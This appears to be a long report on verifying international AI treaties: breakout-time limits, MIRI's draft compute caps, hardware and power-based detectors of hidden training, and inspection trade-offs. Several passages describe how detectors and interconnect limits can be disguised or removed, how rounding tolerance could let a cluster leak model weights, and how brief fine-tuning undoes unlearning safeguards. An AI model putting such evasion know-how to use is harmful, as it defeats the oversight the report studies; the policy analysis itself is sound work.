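The September 2026 LessWrong post that borrows from the Iran deal starts with how long the conversion should take, rather than with a limit on any one part. Its author would set the permitted level so that a skilled, well-resourced team would need at least two to three years to get from there to a gravely dangerous system, meaning AI that can fully automate its own improvement or help somebody carry out a biological attack. The margin is wide so that even if the estimate were badly wrong, institutions would still have the year that the author thinks they need.

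The limits could then vary. A stronger model with a given number of chips might have the same breakout time as a weaker one with twice as many. If a method that made training 20 per cent more efficient leaked, the authority could order developers to delete their best permitted model and go back to the previous one. The author thinks the leading companies are only one or two years from full self-improvement, and would begin by destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1.

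Under a tool-only commitment, the breakout target would be an autonomous agent, and chip limits would have to be severe to delay it. Suppose training a frontier agent takes 10²⁵ operations and each chip performs 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A limit that made training take a year would leave the developer about 3,200 chips, far too few to serve a popular chatbot. Stretching the DeepSWE run, which took six days on 64 chips, to a year would require a limit of one chip.

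A cap on chips could therefore delay a frontier agent by a year, but not a rough one. To delay a rough agent that long, the treaty would have to keep models too weak to work well in a loop, and open-weight models make that difficult. The LessWrong author concedes that deleting the leading companies' models would set everyone back only to the best downloadable model, which the author estimates is six to eight months behind. Developers have already trained many open-weight models as agents, so a company that broke its promise could use one and skip the conversion.

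It is also unclear who would calculate the breakout time. Analysts disagreed about Iran's, even though it could be estimated from the number of centrifuges and the kilograms of enriched uranium. The most convincing measurement for AI would be to give a team the permitted models and chips in a guarded building and time how long it took to make an agent, but governments would then have built an agent themselves.

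### MIRI's limits on training and research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. It would instead set fixed limits on computation, banning any training run above 10²⁴ operations and any further training of existing models above 10²³. Runs above 10²² would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, after the developer had shown them all the code and data. Smaller runs would need no approval. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility.

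The draft targets superintelligence, but it would also do much to slow work on a frontier agent. Cursor's further training of Composer 2.5 took roughly 280 times the limit for existing models, so a hedger could do very little of that work early. The draft would do less to slow work on a usable agent. At 10 per cent utilisation, the DeepSWE run took about 3 × 10²¹ operations and OriGent's reinforcement learning about 8 × 10²¹, both too few to need approval. If the work divided evenly, 16 H100s outside any monitored facility could finish the first in 24 days and the second in 62.

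A tool-only treaty would need lower thresholds, so inspectors would have to look for smaller clusters. According to the notes to the draft, a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably is too. The notes describe finding 1,000 chips as uncertain and finding fewer than 100 as possibly quite difficult.

The draft also restricts research, because a fixed limit on computing becomes less effective as methods improve. It cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a legal run of 10²³ operations would achieve what takes 2.4 × 10²⁵ today, almost as much as Cursor used. The estimate comes from the first stage of training, so the trend for agents could be faster or slower.

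According to MIRI's *Summary*, the subjects that the draft would restrict include distributed training, more efficient AI chips, and methods that would greatly improve general-purpose systems. Research on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis could continue. Governments would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and their own intelligence services, which would be easier because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The rules largely don't cover scaffolds, because the draft's definition of frontier methods excludes anything that doesn't change a model's weights, such as prompting.

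An approved list of techniques would suit a tool-only treaty well. Developers could use only the listed techniques in training runs above 10²² FLOP, and negotiators could leave practice on long, multi-step tasks off the list. Inspectors could enforce this because they would already have seen the code and data.

MIRI's team considered the objection that existing chips make breakout too quick. If governments scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. The draft keeps the chips so that people can keep using existing AI, and relies on inspectors to notice cheating and on governments to stop it. That seems a reasonable trade-off if cheating takes a year or more. If the conversion takes days, stopping it depends entirely on how quickly governments respond.

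A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, during which the others could make sure it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence. The NPT requires only three months. North Korea gave notice in 1993, suspended it with one day to go, and announced in 2003 that it would leave after the remaining day. A longer period would give neighbours time to prepare if a country left honestly, and would deprive a dishonest country of a legal excuse, but it wouldn't slow a country that broke the treaty without leaving.

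### Why reinforcement learning looks like serving customers

When a chip serves customers, it reads a question and writes an answer one token at a time, which the industry calls inference. During reinforcement learning, a chip reads a practice task and writes an attempt in the same way. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), explains that developers use the same software for both jobs. In the measurements they collected, writing attempts took about 70 to more than 90 per cent of the time in each training round, compared with 49 and 58 per cent in their own smaller tests. In one run described in *RollPacker* (2025), the chips spent 71 per cent of the time writing attempts, 7 per cent scoring them and 22 per cent updating the weights.

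A developer can also divide these jobs among different chips. Suppose it has 10,000 chips and uses 8,500 to write and score attempts and 1,500 to update the weights. An inspector who measured the 8,500 would correctly find that they were doing inference. The developer could declare the 1,500 used for training, because a tool-only developer is allowed to train its tools.

Practice produces a pattern of chip activity that serving customers doesn't. Chips that finish a round early sit idle together, and then the developer must send the new weights to every chip that writes attempts. But overlapping the rounds, as Cursor does, makes the pattern less clear, and a developer trying to hide practice could fill the idle time with real customers' requests.

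### What meters and counters can detect

In 2026 several teams tested ways to recognise training from outside the software, mainly with limits on large training runs in mind. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Across 1,404 runs of 162 different jobs, their detector identified training with 98.2 per cent accuracy. They then spent five rounds disguising the training and improving the detector. In the last round, the person hiding the training could study the detector. The improved detector was right 43 to 87 per cent of the time against new disguises of this kind.

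Energy use can reveal training. Updating a model's weights requires a backward pass through its calculation, which takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass, so training on a text uses about three times as much energy as only processing it. The signal is weaker for reinforcement learning, because the chips spend much of their time generating attempts rather than updating weights. Most of Rahman and Tajdari's training runs were supervised training or fine-tuning, so it is unclear how well their detector would recognise reinforcement learning.

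The detector also misclassified about 3 per cent of non-training samples as training. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, none of them training, that would produce about 300 false alarms at every check. Inspectors would have to raise the detection threshold or look for signs that persisted for hours across many chips.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 chip, because an owner could fake the chip's own readings. They could separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy from five-second recordings. The disguises they tried reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent, and even the best of these usually failed once they added a check for the brief dip in power when the weights change.

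Every training recording in that test included at least one complete weight update. In reinforcement learning, updates can be hours apart. If a chip spends 12 per cent of its time on them, as in the OriGent run, one recording made at a random moment would usually miss them, but 40 such recordings would have a 99.4 per cent chance of including one. The inspector would need to put the probe on the right chips and leave it there.

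A third method needs only one meter for a whole building. In large training runs, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results together, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used this rhythm to detect at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs in simulated power data, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. The best disguise kept 13 per cent of runs hidden for a full day, but in a small experiment a model trained that way needed 93 per cent more computing to learn as much. The researchers warn that innocent work, such as testing a finished model in bulk, can produce a similar rhythm.

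These results are encouraging for a treaty that bans training. But under a tool-only commitment, a correct alarm might mean only that the developer was improving a tool. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that the distinction between training and inference may become unreliable as the two grow more alike.

A treaty could make the meters more useful by requiring developers to train models and run them in separate data centres. Training would happen only in designated buildings, where inspectors could examine the tasks. Every other data centre would run only models whose weights the inspectors had registered, so any training there would be a violation, whatever its purpose. This proposal is inferred from the detection work, not taken from a published plan. Companies could no longer move chips between training and serving customers as demand changed, which could be expensive.

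### Hardware that reports or refuses

Inspectors would then have to confirm that a serving chip was running the registered weights. One way to do this is attestation, in which the chip produces a signed record of what it has run, which the owner can't alter. Rahman and Tajdari say their own method would need readings that are safe from tampering, a signature that stops the owner from substituting old data, and protection for the monitoring software. According to the notes to MIRI's draft, ideal hardware of this kind would take two to five years to develop, and technicians might fit it to existing chips in one to two years if governments had already located those chips.

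MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes another approach, which doesn't depend on trusting the chips. Devices record the data passing into and out of a group of chips, and inspectors pick entries at random and rerun them on isolated computers. If the developer has changed the weights since registering them, the answers shouldn't match. According to the overview, the system could also check that a company used only approved models and scaffolds, which is close to what a tool-only commitment requires. The records would show a history of actions and results growing from one call to the next, but not whether an employee who approved each action had read it.

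When inspectors re-run a cluster's work to check it, the results must match the original very closely. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) estimates that if inspectors tolerate small rounding differences, a cheat can hide about 0.1 bits of data in each token. A cluster of 200,000 chips, each writing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports re-running work with every bit matching, which would close this gap. According to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, simpler checks on totals, such as the share of computing that goes to training, are probably not enough to expose secret development.

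These checks all depend on access, and a developer that has decided to break out can expel the inspectors. Hardware that physically restricts what the chips can do would keep working until somebody removed it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested a limit on how fast groups of chips can exchange data. In their small experiment with four chips, training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between machines, while answering text questions sent about 10 kilobytes. A limit of one megabyte a second let inference continue but made large training runs impractically slow. But they implemented the limit in software on the owner's own machines, so the owner could easily defeat it.

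Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that the limit may not stop reinforcement learning, which is mostly inference. The limit's effect would depend on how the developer sent out new weights. A one-terabyte model would take 11.6 days to cross a link of one megabyte a second, so copying alone would take about 590 days over 51 rounds of practice. But developers can use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A one-gigabyte addition would cross the link in 17 minutes. The developer could also remove the limiter, and nobody seems to have measured how long that would take in a large data centre.

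### Can a model resist conversion?

If hardware can't enforce the delay, a company could in principle train a tool model so that later attempts to turn it into an agent would fail or take a very long time. The closest research is on ways to stop users of open-weight models from removing safeguards, such as those that keep a model from helping with weapons.

The results so far are poor. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that methods meant to make removing a safeguard nearly as laborious as retraining the model are promising but hard to make robust. Some try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but they tend to hide it instead of removing it. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone leading unlearning methods. Even where unlearning works, a user may be able to supply the missing facts in a prompt.

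*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that some models withstand thousands of fine-tuning steps, but that these may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. *TamperBench* (2026) says progress is also hard to judge because researchers have used different attacks and measures. It tests 21 models against the same nine attacks.

Agency would probably be harder to remove from a model than knowledge of weapons. A tool model can work without a recipe for nerve gas, but it needs to plan, write code and learn from error messages, and those skills are most of what an agent needs. Making the model resistant to fine-tuning wouldn't stop a scaffold from using them, because a scaffold doesn't require fine-tuning.

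Unlike the outsiders considered in this research, the developer can also keep a copy of the model from before the protection was added. Tamper resistance might delay a thief or a company that had licensed the model, but it would work against the developer only if inspectors could be sure that no earlier copy survived.

### Concrete, seals and bolted hatches

Arms control has had trouble with promises that are easy to undo. Some of the steps Iran took under the 2015 nuclear deal were harder to reverse than others. It filled the core of its unfinished reactor at Arak with concrete, and rebuilding the core would have taken years. It sent about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. It also took about 13,000 centrifuges out of service, but kept them in storage under IAEA seals. Iran could break a seal in a minute, but the inspectors would know, and reinstalling the centrifuges would still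 take months.

New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, capped long-range nuclear weapons and let each side meet the cap by converting launchers as well as scrapping them. The United States disabled four missile tubes on each of its 14 Ohio-class submarines and converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons. In 2018 Russia complained that it could not confirm that the work had made the launchers unusable for nuclear weapons. It suspected that American crews could reverse the changes to the submarines, which included bolting the hatches shut. The United States replied that its methods met the treaty's terms. The two governments had not settled the matter when Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

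Two experienced governments argued for years over whether 56 missile tubes were really out of use, even though the tubes were few and each was more than ten metres long. A tool-only treaty would rely on changes that are much easier to reverse. A developer that had closed its models' access to email, or limited its scaffold to ten steps, could undo the change in an afternoon. Deleting a model would be more permanent if no copies remained, but an inspector who watched a company erase the weights could not tell whether there was a copy on a disk elsewhere.

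The closest AI equivalent to a lasting physical barrier is a shortage of something that takes a long time to replace. A company that has scrapped most of its chips has to buy more, and a company that never trained a very strong model has to train one. Limits on chips and model strength are therefore the most convincing to outsiders, but they also burden honest developers the most.

### What inspectors would learn

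Under the less burdensome rules, developers keep the parts and inspectors check how they are used, which requires closer inspection. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts how the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compared missile silos with biotechnology to show why some weapons are easier to control than others. A silo is large, stays in one place and is relatively easy to tell from anything civilian. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may hold commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. Vaynman and Volpe therefore ask both how easily inspectors can tell military from civilian uses and how closely the two are mixed.

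Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, places computing between these cases. A big data centre is as visible as a silo, but the same chips may serve customers, spies and researchers on the same day. The parts of an agent seem more like the fermenter, because the same practice task can test a tool or train an agent.

Daley worries most that better inspection also makes spying easier. An inspector checking that a training run stayed within a limit might also learn how fast a country can mobilise its chips, which sites do military work and how a leading company organises its experiments. Analysts could store records that look harmless and learn more from them later with stronger AI. A government that fears this will release less data. Its rivals will then be less certain that it is complying, and opponents of the treaty in those countries can use that doubt to demand closer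 inspection, which renews the fear of spying.

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar quarrel in 1963 while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. Khrushchev offered three visits a year and Washington asked for seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not scientific findings. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

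His example for AI is an agreement to declare large training runs, which mostly requires inspectors to measure computing. A tool-only treaty would often require them to read the tasks and the training code, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. Close inspection could also spread the latency it was meant to control, because the tasks and code show how to build an agent. Inspectors who studied twenty thousand tasks at one company could take home much of what their own country would need for a conversion.

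Daley proposes a partial remedy he calls filterability. The equipment should let inspectors confirm that a developer is complying without learning anything else, and let the developer check what information has left the building. For a tool-only treaty, a sealed computer on the site might read the training tasks and report only whether any ran to more than, say, twenty steps. Both sides would have to trust the computer, and a developer could try to cut one long task into many short ones. Daley cites early work that reduced leaks in six small verification tasks, but says it doesn't show that the idea would work against a government.

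He also wants the checks to run during training. If inspectors discover a forbidden run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, he writes, they have provided "information, not a warning". He proposes a fast procedure for challenging anything suspicious and penalties that increase gradually.
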